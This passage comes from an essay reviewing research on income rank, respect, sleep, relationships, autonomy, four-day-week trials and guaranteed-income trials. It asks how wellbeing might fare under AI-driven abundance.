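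Researchers often try to deal with this by comparing people or countries that are alike in other respects, but this can remove part of the effect they are looking for. Suppose a pay rise lets a man afford treatment for a bad back, and he becomes happier because the pain stops. If researchers compare him only with people in equally good health, his extra income will seem to have done nothing. Oparina and colleagues find no independent effect of income in rich countries after controlling for health and social support. This could mean that people there gain nothing from more income, or that they gain from it by becoming healthier.

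Correlations over time can also be misleading. Albinsky repeated the test of growth using years of life lost to pollution instead of output, and the results implied that countries became happier as pollution worsened. The Republic of Congo and Benin, for example, had large gains in happiness while pollution rose. He doesn't believe that pollution makes people happy and has little confidence in the result. A similar result for output from the same method deserves the same caution.

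Correlations can still be evidence against a plateau. If satisfaction stopped rising for everyone at 75,000 dollars, people on 150,000 wouldn't report higher satisfaction than people on 75,000, unless something else that raises satisfaction kept increasing with income. To measure the effect of money itself, researchers need cases in which chance decides who gets it, such as lotteries and cash trials. Albinsky defends growth by citing trials in which doubling income adds about 0.2 points, close to the Gallup estimate. Plant objects that only some people in a trial get richer, so part of their gain may come from moving ahead of others.

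## How much does status matter?

Plant's objection to the cash trials matters only if people care about their standing relative to others, and the baseline view holds only if they care about it less than they care about sleep, company and control. The two kinds of status, income rank and the respect of people one knows, need separate answers because a person can have one without the other. The evidence for the baseline view is fairly good on income rank and much weaker on respect.

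### Rank in income

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and Happiness*, tested whether life satisfaction follows people's income or their place in the income ranking. They used 86,679 answers that British adults gave between 1997 and 2004, in a survey that returned to the same households. They defined rank as

rank = number of people in the group with a lower income ÷ number of other people in the group,

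so the richest person scores 1 and the poorest 0. After adjusting for things like age, marital status and employment, they found that the richest were 0.29 standard deviations more satisfied than the poorest. Income by itself also predicted satisfaction, at about 0.07 standard deviations per doubling. But when they put both into the same calculation, rank kept its whole effect and income had none.

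Taken literally, this result means that tripling everyone's income wouldn't change their satisfaction, and neither would a guaranteed minimum that left the order of incomes unchanged. The second claim is hard to believe of people who can't reliably afford food. Few of the Britons in the survey can have been that poor, so the result is probably weak evidence about life below the minimum.

Rank also predicted satisfaction only slightly better than income did. The model with rank accounted for 8.38 percent of the variation in satisfaction, and the one with income for 8.26 percent. When Boyce and colleagues looked only at changes within the same person's life, the effect of moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top shrank to 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of what usually counts as a small effect. Year-to-year changes in reported income are noisy, which would make the effect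 look smaller than it is. Still, much of the original gap seems to reflect lasting differences between high-ranking and low-ranking people.

Erzo Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched a survey of Americans to average earnings in the areas where they lived. People with the same income were less happy if their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same fall in happiness as a similar drop in the person's own income. If the two effects cancel when everyone's income rises, this would explain the Easterlin paradox. Luttmer had answers from the same people at two dates, so he could largely rule out that unhappy people had moved to rich areas. But neighbours' earnings didn't rise at random, and an area where earnings rise may also become more expensive.

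In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. In an experiment reported in *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) e-mailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The e-mail raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to nearly half, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

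Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction with work and pay by 0.1 standard deviations. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Employees above the median were no more satisfied than before. Only 28 percent of staff visited the site because of the e-mail, so the effect on employees below the median who visited it could be up to 3.6 times as large, or 0.36 standard deviations.

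Because the researchers chose at random whom to e-mail, this is good evidence that learning about colleagues' pay caused the dissatisfaction, though only about a fifth of staff answered the survey. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rank itself, because one of the three questions behind the satisfaction score was whether the employee's pay was fair. Someone who doesn't mind being the lowest-paid person in the office may still object to earning less than a colleague for the same work. The survey also didn't cover satisfaction with life as a whole.

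Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) did look at life as a whole, in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*. In 2001 Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could check what a neighbour or cousin earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, he found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29 percent after the change, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. Both gaps widened more among people with better internet access, which makes it more likely that the website was the cause. If it was, about 22 percent of the new happiness gap (29/129) came from people knowing more about one another's incomes. The wider gap doesn't show whether the average Norwegian became less happy.

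The studies in California and Norway both identify the causal effect of information about people's rank, rather than of a change in rank. Someone's rank does change when a neighbour wins the lottery, and Card and colleagues cite a study by Peter Kuhn and others that found people no less happy after their neighbours won. Kuhn's team did find that people living next door to winners in the Netherlands spent more on cars, which fits Robert Frank's account of spending races. Perhaps a neighbour's lottery win hurts less than a colleague's higher salary because it is obviously luck and doesn't reflect badly on anyone else.

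Income rank probably affects wellbeing, but modestly, and more through feeling behind than feeling ahead. In the three-person model, one person's gain in rank always equalled someone else's loss. The California results look worse, since the lower-paid lost and nobody gained. Boyce and colleagues found that people gave those above them 1.75 times as much weight as those below. With that weighting, someone exactly in the middle of the ranking feels as if only 36 percent of the others were poorer.

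If comparison does more harm than good, a government could raise average wellbeing by making comparison less common, even though it can't raise everyone's rank. Norway has tried something like this. Since 2014, according to the American Economic Association, Norwegians have been able to see who searched for their tax records, which might discourage people from snooping on their friends.

### What the ladder question measures

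Luttmer, Perez-Truglia and Boyce's team used plain questions about happiness or satisfaction, but the world happiness rankings use Gallup's ladder. The evidence O'Connor cites against the ladder is *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024), in which August Nilsson and colleagues asked 1,581 British adults to describe what the question brought to mind. Some saw the usual version, and others saw versions without the ladder or without the words "top" and "bottom". The usual version led people to write more about power and wealth, and less about relationships and wellbeing in a broader sense.

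This matters when researchers compare status with other causes of wellbeing. Suppose a lonely executive and a sociable cleaner would both rate their life satisfaction at 7. If the ladder question makes them think of money and position, the executive might answer 8 and the cleaner 6. A researcher with only the ladder scores would conclude that income matters more than company, although the two are equally satisfied.

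Some results that bear directly on the baseline view may also have this problem. Kahneman and Deaton found that being alone mattered less than income for people's ladder ratings but far more for their feelings. Some of that difference is probably real, because judging one's life isn't the same as having a good day, and the wording may explain some of the rest. Allowing for the wording helps the baseline view a little, but it doesn't affect the Norwegian or Californian results.

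### Which goods people compare

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn 50,000 dollars a year and everyone else 25,000. In the second, they would earn 100,000 dollars and everyone else 200,000. Harvard Magazine reports that of 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, 48 percent chose the first world, where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else. Even people who care about their rank in income, though, may not care about rank in everything.

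The answers were quite different for other goods. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the researchers' finding that people cared most about relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and least in holiday time. In a later survey by the same pair, health and safety were also among the goods where relative position mattered least to people.

These answers are encouraging for a guaranteed minimum, because health care would keep most of its value if everybody had it. They also suggest that a society could avoid some of the competition for rank by taking part of AI's gains as time off instead of goods. The difference between goods is a matter of degree, though. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) reports that relative amounts also matter for holidays and insurance, and that absolute amounts matter even for cars and houses.

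The choices were hypothetical, and they don't show that people would be happier in the world they picked. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about prices. In an expensive city, someone on 100,000 dollars can be outbid for a flat if everyone else has 200,000. Respondents could therefore have sensibly preferred the first world to avoid being outbid, without wanting to look down on anyone.

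### Respect from people one knows

Respect seems to matter more for wellbeing than income rank does. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus et al., 2011) reports four studies of "sociometric status", the respect and admiration a person has in groups such as friends or colleagues. All four measured wellbeing by combining life satisfaction with good and bad feelings.

One study measured respect among 80 American students in 12 groups, including sororities and military training units, by combining members' ratings of one another with self-ratings and a count of leadership posts. A student who was one standard deviation higher in respect was about 0.35 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. Having a richer family than the rest of the group made almost no difference (0.02). In a survey of 315 adults around the United States, respect also predicted wellbeing much better than income and education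 combined.

To test for cause, the researchers showed 228 people a picture of a ladder. Some compared themselves with a person on the bottom rung, who had no respect or influence in any group, and others with a widely admired person at the top. Those who compared themselves with the person at the bottom reported higher wellbeing, by a little over half a standard deviation on a rough calculation. When the ladder stood for wealth, education and jobs, it made no difference which end people compared themselves with. The experiment shows only how a few minutes of imagination affect people's answers.

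The fourth study followed 116 business students from just before graduation until nine months after. Their average household income rose from the $35,000–50,000 bracket to the $75,000–100,000 bracket, but their average life satisfaction barely moved, from 5.07 to 5.12 on a 7-point scale. Students tended to become happier if they were more respected in their new workplace than they had been among their classmates, and less happy if they were less respected. The students rated their own standing, so a better mood could have made them think that colleagues admired them more.

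This finding may still fit the baseline view that relationships and autonomy matter more than status, because respect may matter mostly through those two things. Anderson and colleagues also used the survey of 315 adults to examine why respect might matter. The link between respect and wellbeing shrank by half when they compared people who felt equally influential in their groups. It shrank by 70 percent, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, when they compared people who felt equally accepted. Feeling accepted is a large part of having good relationships, and having a say in what one's group does is close to autonomy.

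Both sides can use this result. Supporters of the baseline view can say that people really need acceptance, which doesn't require standing above anyone. Opponents can reply that groups include and listen to the people they respect, so good relationships are partly a reward for high standing. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the relationships or the standing came first. If status means respect, it makes little sense to ask whether relationships matter more than status, because being respected is part of having good relationships.

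Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) side with the opponent in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*. They review research from several fields and conclude that people everywhere want status for its own sake, not only as a means of belonging. By status they mean the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. Acceptance has a different basis, since a woman can value an old friend without looking up to her.

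This conflicts with Deci and Ryan, who leave status off their list of needs. The reviewers answer that the findings that make status look unimportant are mostly about money, power or good looks rather than respect. People defer to a powerful boss because they have to, but they defer willingly to a colleague they respect. Their answer also weakens the evidence from Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, in which people rated power last, because someone can disapprove of power and still want respect very much.

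If respect depends on seeming useful, AI could make it harder to earn. A neighbour who can fix boilers or read a contract may lose some respect once everyone has a machine that does these things better. AI should threaten acceptance less, because friends don't usually choose one another for their expertise. Respect also doesn't depend only on whether someone's help is the best available, since people still admire strong chess players decades after computers overtook them.

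### Whether everyone can stand high somewhere

Each group in a country has its own ranking of respect, whereas the country has only one ranking of incomes. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland note that athletic ability earns respect in a sports team but very little among engineers, and people tend to choose settings in which they have higher standing. A defender of the baseline view can therefore reply that status isn't so scarce, because with enough choirs, clubs and workplaces, most people could stand high in at least one.

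Whether the reply works depends on how people combine their ranks in different groups. Suppose three friends belong to the same three groups, and nobody else does.

| | Choir | Football team | Workplace | Average place | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Ben | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Carla | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 1st |

If wellbeing depends on a person's average rank across groups, the extra groups only even out the differences between the three friends, because their combined average is always second. If it depends on a person's best rank, all three are as well off as the winner of a single contest. Real people are probably somewhere in between. Ana can spend more evenings at choir and care less about work, but she can't ignore her rank at work if she spends forty hours a week there.

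The table also depends on different people coming first in different groups. In the survey of 315 adults, people who reported high standing in one of their three most important groups tended to report it in the others too. The published figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.35 between any two groups, which is low enough that someone could easily have much higher standing in one group than in another. But confidence and an outgoing manner help almost everywhere, and a shy person with few skills may have low standing in every group she joins.

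*Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) found evidence that people want more respect than others get, and would not be content with simply having enough. If that is right, a choir whose members all admire one another equally would leave part of this desire unmet. Yet the questionnaires that link respect to wellbeing mostly use statements such as "Others admire me", which every member of that choir could truthfully agree with. The average answer in the national survey was 5.16 out of 7, so most people seem to feel fairly well respected already.

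Having more groups also doesn't reduce the competition for houses and school places. If Ana and a richer family both want the house next to the good school, being the best singer in town won't help her outbid them.

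## Do sleep, relationships and autonomy cause wellbeing?

Sleep, relationships and autonomy may not have large effects on wellbeing, even if income rank has only a modest one. People who feel well tend to sleep better, make friends more easily and probably feel more in control, so surveys that link these things to wellbeing can't show which causes which. Researchers have run many experiments on sleep and fewer on autonomy. They have run hardly any on close relationships, because they can't randomly assign people a spouse or an old friend.

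### Better sleep and longer sleep

*Improving sleep quality leads to better mental health* (Scott, Webb and colleagues, 2021) combined 65 randomised trials with 8,608 participants. In each trial, one group received a treatment that improved its sleep compared with a control group, and researchers measured both groups' mental health, typically about twelve weeks later. Most of the treatments were a form of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which aims to change people's habits and worries about sleep.

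On average, the treated groups' mental health was 0.53 standard deviations better than the control groups'. Depression improved by 0.63 and anxiety by about 0.5. The treatments that improved sleep most also tended to improve mental health most. Trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.35, still a small-to-medium effect.

In trials that followed people for six months or longer, the benefit was only 0.18, but sleep also improved less than half as much as in the shorter trials (0.44 against 1.03). So the benefit may have shrunk because people started sleeping badly again, not because they got used to sleeping well. That would support the baseline view, since it would mean that good sleep keeps benefiting people for as long as they get it.

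Scott and colleagues included only trials in which the treatment clearly improved sleep, because a treatment that leaves sleep unchanged can't show what better sleep does. But this selection can exaggerate the effect. Suppose ten teams test a useless treatment, and in one trial the treated group happens to have an easy month. Its members report better sleep and better moods, so the review includes only that trial. In 31 comparisons where sleep hadn't clearly improved, mental health was only 0.12 standard deviations better. Scott and colleagues take this smaller difference as a sign that sleep was responsible for the larger one in the included trials. They are probably right, but a simple average of all 103 comparisons would be about 0.4 standard deviations.

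Some of the improvement in depression scores also occurs because several of the questionnaires include questions about sleep and tiredness. Most anxiety questionnaires don't, so the improvement in anxiety is harder to attribute to the questions. Depression and anxiety are not the same as life satisfaction, so these trials are mainly evidence about emotional wellbeing.

In *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor*, Bessone, Rao and colleagues (2021) got a much less encouraging result in Chennai, India. Wrist monitors showed that low-income adults there slept only 5.5 hours a night, although they spent about 8 hours in bed. For three weeks, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group advice, encouragement and items such as earplugs to help them sleep at home. The group slept 27 minutes longer a night, but their wellbeing, thinking and productivity didn't detectably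 improve. Short afternoon naps at the workplace did improve all three, though the effects were small and the naps took up working time.

The two results are compatible because longer sleep and better sleep are different treatments. The people in Chennai got their extra sleep by spending more time in bed, where they still woke up often. Insomnia therapists often ask patients to spend less time in bed at first, so that they are tired enough to sleep through the night. The table shows what each approach could do for someone who sleeps 5.5 of their 8 hours in bed. The second row assumes that they still spend the same share of their time in bed awake, and the third is an invented example of the therapy.

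| | Time in bed | Asleep | Awake in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 h | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Longer sleep, as in Chennai | 8 h 39 min | 5 h 57 min | 2 h 42 min |
| Better sleep, as in insomnia therapy | 6 h | 5 h 30 min | 30 min |

The therapy spares her two hours of lying awake but gives her no extra sleep. The naps in Chennai may have worked for a similar reason, since the workplace was probably quieter and more comfortable than most participants' homes. Three weeks may also have been too short for extra sleep at night to have its full effect.

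There is good evidence that treating bad sleep makes people feel better, but much less evidence that people who already sleep soundly would gain from another half hour of sleep. Scott and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a third of the general population had symptoms of insomnia. More free time won't necessarily help these people, because many of them already spend enough time in bed.

### Why happy people have more company

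In 2025 a commission of the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that loneliness affects one in six people. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) links it to more than 871,000 deaths a year. Some of that link may exist because poor health causes loneliness. A man too ill to manage stairs may stop visiting his friends, so his illness may cause both his loneliness and his early death. Mood also affects how much people socialize, because people enjoy inviting a cheerful colleague to dinner and someone who is depressed may turn invitations down.

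Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to have company for a short time. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Epley and Schroeder (2014) asked some commuters in the Chicago area to talk to a stranger on the way to work, others to sit alone, and others to travel as usual. Those who talked to someone enjoyed the journey most, although other commuters predicted that they would enjoy talking to a stranger least. Cheerfulness can't explain the difference, because the commuters didn't choose their group. But the experiment only measured enjoyment of a single commute, and a marriage or long friendship may affect wellbeing differently.

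Another way to test for causation is to follow the same people for years. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used a German survey that followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years. People who married and stayed married had been more satisfied than average well before the wedding, so a simple comparison of married and single people overstates the effect of marriage. The death of a spouse is a better test, because the survivor's mood rarely causes it. Widowed people's life satisfaction fell sharply and took years to recover. But bereavement also takes away income and practical help, and losing a spouse isn't the same as having little company in general.

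*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi et al., 2011) found that programmes for lonely people reduced loneliness by only about 0.2 standard deviations in randomised trials. The most successful programmes helped people change how they thought about others, for example by questioning their expectation of rejection. Programmes that mainly created chances to meet did less. Even if a government paid for clubs and bus fares, and people had more free time to use them, this might therefore do little for the loneliest.

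People usually cite the World Happiness Report, an annual publication based largely on Gallup's ladder question, as evidence that relationships matter. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the report uses having someone to count on, output per person, a sense of freedom and other factors to help explain why countries differ in happiness. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because happy people are quicker to say they can count on their friends.

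The *World Happiness Report 2026* (Oxford Wellbeing Research Centre, 2026) is mostly about social media. It reports that over the past decade, life evaluations among people under 25 fell by almost a point out of 10 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but rose on average elsewhere. The centre says that heavy social media use appears to contribute to the drop in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, especially among girls. In one chapter of the report (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), Haidt and Rausch argue that the harm to adolescents is large enough to show up across whole populations.

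All four countries are rich, and few of these young people can have fallen below the material minimum during the decade, so something other than poverty must have made them less satisfied. But the decline fits both the baseline view and the status view, because social media could do harm by replacing time with friends, keeping teenagers up at night or inviting comparison with prettier and richer people.

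In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random selection of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from seeing people and how much from being off Facebook.

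We can be fairly confident that company makes people happier, but much less confident about how much. The large gaps in surveys, such as the one Kahneman and Deaton found between people who spent a day alone and those who didn't, are probably larger than the effect itself.

### Autonomy, wealth and individualism

The best experiments on autonomy come from workplaces, where managers can give some teams more control than others. *Does a Flexibility/Support Organizational Initiative Improve High-Tech Employees' Well-Being?* (Moen, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) studied 867 IT workers at an American company. Randomly selected groups got more say over when and where they worked, and their supervisors learned to be more supportive of their lives outside work. Over a year, the changes reduced burnout and stress and raised job satisfaction, but mostly among employees who had joined the study before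 the company announced a merger, perhaps because control over one's hours matters less to people who fear losing their jobs.

Consulting employees doesn't always give them much control over their work, and it isn't enough by itself to improve their wellbeing. *Effect of a participatory organizational-level occupational health intervention on job satisfaction* reports on a programme meant to involve staff in improving their working conditions. Over two years, job satisfaction, exhaustion and sleep improved no more in workplaces with the programme than in those without it. Exhaustion fell in both groups, and it fell somewhat more in the control group.

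*What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (Fischer and Boer, 2011) provides the main evidence for whole countries. It combined studies of 420,599 people in 63 countries to compare how well a country's wealth and its individualism predicted its average wellbeing. Individualism is the degree to which a culture expects people to make their own choices instead of following their group. Each outcome was a form of distress, such as anxiety or burnout, so high wellbeing here means low distress.

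Fischer and Boer found that individualism predicted wellbeing more consistently than wealth did. Where wealth alone predicted wellbeing, its effect disappeared once they added individualism to the analysis, according to HealthDay's *Freedom More Important to Happiness Than Wealth, Study Finds*. *Money, Autonomy & Happiness*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Victoria University of Wellington, concludes that money leads to autonomy but "does not add to well-being or happiness".

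The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If money reduces anxiety by making people freer, comparing countries with equal individualism hides that benefit, as with the man who could afford treatment for his back. Rich countries also tend to be individualist, so the effects of wealth and individualism are hard to separate with only 63 countries.

Individualism also differs from autonomy. A woman who lives with her parents because she wants to is acting autonomously, even though an individualist might expect her to move out. Fischer and Boer found signs that independence can go too far. Medical Xpress' *Money can't buy happiness* (2011) reports that in some of the most individualist societies, such as the United States, greater independence from family seems to go with more stress. If so, autonomy can get in the way of relationships, another part of the baseline view,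 because people who are free to move away from their relatives also see less of them.

*Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues, 2003) tested autonomy more directly with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. The researchers asked them why they followed various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed the customs because they agreed with them had higher wellbeing than people who did so under pressure. Tay and Diener's much larger survey also linked autonomy with wellbeing across world regions.

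These are also correlations, and contented people may find it easier to agree with what their society expects. Still, they weaken an objection based on Schwartz and Bardi's African samples, because people who rank self-direction low may still be worse off when others force them to do things. To respect this, a government would have to leave people free to choose traditional lives as well as unconventional ones.

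### A four-day week at full pay

When workers become more productive, employers can pass on the gain as time off instead of higher pay. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this, a trial of the four-day week. It involved 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six English-speaking countries, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. The companies first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. For the next six months, employees were supposed to work 80 percent of their usual hours for full pay.

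New Atlas' *Four-day workweek makes for healthier, more satisfied workers* reports that the average working week fell from about 39 hours to 34, not quite reaching the 80 percent target of about 31. With salaries unchanged, this is equivalent to a 15 percent rise in hourly pay, taken entirely as time off.

The researchers compared these employees with 285 others at 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Burnout fell in the trial companies, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, though physical health improved least. None of this happened in the comparison companies. The employees whose own hours fell most improved the most. Fan told Cara, in *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*, that the gains were still there six months after the trial ended, which makes it less likely that they came only from novelty.

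Fan and colleagues also looked for what had produced the gains. They compared people whose sleep, for example, had changed by the same amount, to see how much of the benefit of shorter hours remained. Suppose burnout falls by 10 points more in trial companies than elsewhere, but by only 4 points more among people whose sleep changed equally. Sleep would then account for 60 percent of the gain. In the actual trial, fewer sleep problems, less fatigue and greater "work ability" (how capable people felt at their jobs) together explained much of the benefit. Shorter hours still predicted better wellbeing after adjusting for these factors, especially for burnout and job satisfaction.

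Only some of this supports the baseline view. Its list includes sleep but not competence, and feeling capable counts as competence. People gained only slightly more control over their schedules, so autonomy seems to have played a small part. Fatigue is linked to burnout partly by definition, since exhaustion is a large part of what psychologists mean by burnout. The trial didn't randomly assign better sleep, so some people may have slept better because they were less burned out.

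The increase in sleep time may have been small. In a separate German trial, people on a four-day week slept 38 minutes more per week than those on five days, according to Fortune (2024). That is five to six minutes a night, far less than the extra sleep that had no measurable effect in Chennai. If shorter weeks improve sleep, they probably do so mainly by reducing stress at bedtime.

Relationships may have improved too. In a British pilot of a four-day week with 61 companies, staff became more satisfied with their relationships and found it easier to fit work around family and friends, according to UKRI's *A four-day working week improves mental and physical health*. But the pilot had no control group, so other changes during those months could have contributed.

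The main weakness of Fan and colleagues' trial is that the companies volunteered. A company that signs up probably expects the shorter week to work, and may already treat its staff well. The comparison companies had also been interested, which reduces this problem a little, but whatever stopped them from joining might also have kept their employees' wellbeing from improving. All 12 comparison companies were American, and a disproportionate number were charities or social services.

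The trial has other problems. Most participants were white, had degrees and worked in offices or non-profits (Dolan, 2025, *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*). They rated their own wellbeing, and anyone who wanted to keep the extra day off had a reason to rate it highly. The companies also reorganised work when they cut hours, so employees may have felt better partly because they had fewer pointless meetings. Fan would prefer a trial that assigned companies to shorter hours at random, but says willing companies are hard to find. A smaller British trial now under way will check people's answers against sleep monitors, blood tests and brain scans (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*).

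*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Swedish public-sector workplaces in 2005 and 2006. Workplaces randomly assigned to shorter hours cut the week from about 39 hours to 29 at full pay for 18 months. Among 580 social workers, carers, call-centre staff and others, those with shorter hours slept better and felt less stressed, on both working days and days off. They did more housework on working days but also had 53 more minutes a day for rest and recovery.

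The Swedish workplaces received money to hire extra staff, so nobody had to fit five days' work into four. In this respect, the experiment is more like AI-driven abundance than Fan and colleagues' trial is, with the extra staff doing the work that machines would do. The experiment also makes the results of the voluntary trials harder to dismiss, at least for sleep and stress.

The rest of Utzet and colleagues' review has mixed results. Mental health improved in nine of the eleven studies that measured it, but general health and wellbeing improved in only seven of twelve. One study found that manual workers rated their health slightly lower after France reduced its working week to 35 hours by law. Another found that young women's health ratings improved but young men's got worse, possibly because the men saw fewer chances of promotion. If that explanation is right, shorter hours for everyone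 can leave people who care about getting ahead feeling less healthy.

### What the three cost

Sleep, relationships and autonomy can't be bought, but money makes all three easier to get. Housing is the clearest example. A family sharing one hot room beside a main road can't sleep through the night by trying harder, and in Chennai even earplugs and advice mostly got people to spend longer in bed. They might have needed thicker walls or another room, which cost much more. But once a family has a quiet, comfortable bedroom, a second one won't improve anybody's sleep, so the idea of a material ceiling seems about right for sleep.

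Secure working hours depend on law as well as income. In 2017 Seattle began requiring large retail and food-service employers to tell staff their shifts two weeks ahead. *Improving Health and Economic Security by Reducing Work Schedule Uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) compared workers there with similar workers in other cities and found that the law improved their sleep, happiness and financial security. A guaranteed income could also help, by allowing a waiter to refuse a shift that ends at midnight when the next one starts at seven.

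Money also lets people leave a bad job or a violent partner. Someone with three months' savings can quit a job with a bullying manager before finding another. Being able to leave a violent partner can help even people who stay. Aizer (2010), in *The Gender Wage Gap and Domestic Violence*, found that violence against women in California fell as women's potential wages rose relative to men's. Her explanation is that a woman who could support herself has more bargaining power at home. A guaranteed minimum could also give women this option, depending on who receives it. If the government pays 40,000 dollars a year into a couple's joint account, a husband who controls the account also controls whether his wife can afford to leave, whereas she could take her half with her if it paid each of them 20,000.

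Friendship costs less, but people still need an evening off, a train fare and perhaps a sofa for a visitor to sleep on. A guaranteed minimum could cover all of these. Autonomy, by contrast, has no obvious upper limit. In Killingsworth's data, feeling in control accounted for most of the link between income and mood, and that link continued far above 80,000 dollars a year. More income may therefore keep giving people more choices, such as whether to retire at fifty, long after it has stopped improving their sleep.

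People might not use extra money in these ways, since they could spend it on a bigger car instead. Trials that give people cash can show what they do with it, and one in Germany measured sleep, friendships and autonomy as well as spending.

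## What happened when people were given a guaranteed income

Two recent trials gave adults on modest incomes about a thousand dollars or euros a month for three years, with no conditions on how they spent it. The German recipients felt better throughout, and still did a year and a half after the last payment. The American recipients felt better for about a year, but after that they felt no better than a control group. On the baseline view, the Americans should have benefited more, because they were poorer.

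### Germany: 1,200 euros for people living alone

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports the German trial, which the researchers ran with Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity that supports basic income and funded the trial from donations. More than two million people applied. The researchers selected people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month after tax, and left out anyone on long-term unemployment benefits. From spring 2021, 107 of them, chosen at random, received 1,200 euros a month tax-free, which raised their incomes by 46 to 110 percent. The other 1,580 received only small fees for filling in the same surveys.

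Over the three years, recipients gained 0.379 standard deviations (SD) relative to the control group on an index of mental health, purpose in life and satisfaction. The gain was 0.331 SD six months after the payments ended and 0.362 SD at 18 months.

Satisfaction with income, however, was 0.68 SD higher among recipients six months into the trial but only 0.35 SD higher by the end, and there was no clear difference after the payments stopped. Recipients seem to have got used to the money. By contrast, their satisfaction with their sleep rose by 0.29 SD on average during the trial and was still about that much higher 18 months after it ended. Their satisfaction with work barely changed for the first year and a half, then rose by about 0.24 SD, perhaps because it takes time to retrain or find a better job.

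The gain in purpose in life is the weakest of the main results. Purpose rose by 0.25 SD relative to the control group, but more than half of that came from a decline among the controls. The recipients also happened to start 0.13 SD lower than the controls. Without an adjustment for this, the gain is about 0.12 SD and hard to distinguish from chance. So the trial doesn't do much to change the impression from surveys that money has little to do with meaning.

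Bohmann and colleagues also looked at how recipients lived. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

- Recipients spent 9.8 hours a week with friends, against 8.5 in the control group. Their satisfaction with their social life didn't rise significantly, though.
- They slept 1.2 hours a week longer than the controls, or 2.5 hours longer after an adjustment for how much each group had slept at the start. Only the larger figure, about 20 minutes a night, is statistically distinguishable from zero.
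- They felt more autonomous, by 0.32 SD. The researchers first asked about this after the payments had begun, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had felt equally autonomous before.

These results fit the baseline view's list fairly well. Recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave 7 to 8 percent to relatives, friends and charities, which counters the worry that people would spend it on a bigger car. They spent about 225 euros a month more than the control group on travel and leisure. When the researchers asked them at the end to describe in their own words what the money had done, 72 percent mentioned financial security and 25 percent mentioned freedom of choice.

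The trial can't show that friends, sleep or autonomy produced the gain in wellbeing. A woman who stops worrying about her rent may sleep better and feel happier because the worry is gone, even if better sleep adds little to her happiness.

### The United States: a gain that lasted a year

The American trial had ten times as many recipients. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 around Dallas and Chicago, whose households had earned about 29,900 dollars on average in the year before they enrolled. A random third received 1,000 dollars a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and the rest received 50 dollars a month. According to Bohmann and colleagues, the money came from Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was its president when the study was conceived, and he expected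 some form of national basic income eventually.

In the first year, recipients' life satisfaction, mood and satisfaction with particular areas of life all improved. By the second year the differences were small and statistically insignificant, and near the end the estimates were slightly negative. Averaged over the whole trial, recipients rated their lives 0.04 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had planned to give later surveys more weight in this average, so the first-year gains count for less in it. If the researchers had stopped after twelve months, they would probably have reported that a guaranteed income makes people happier.

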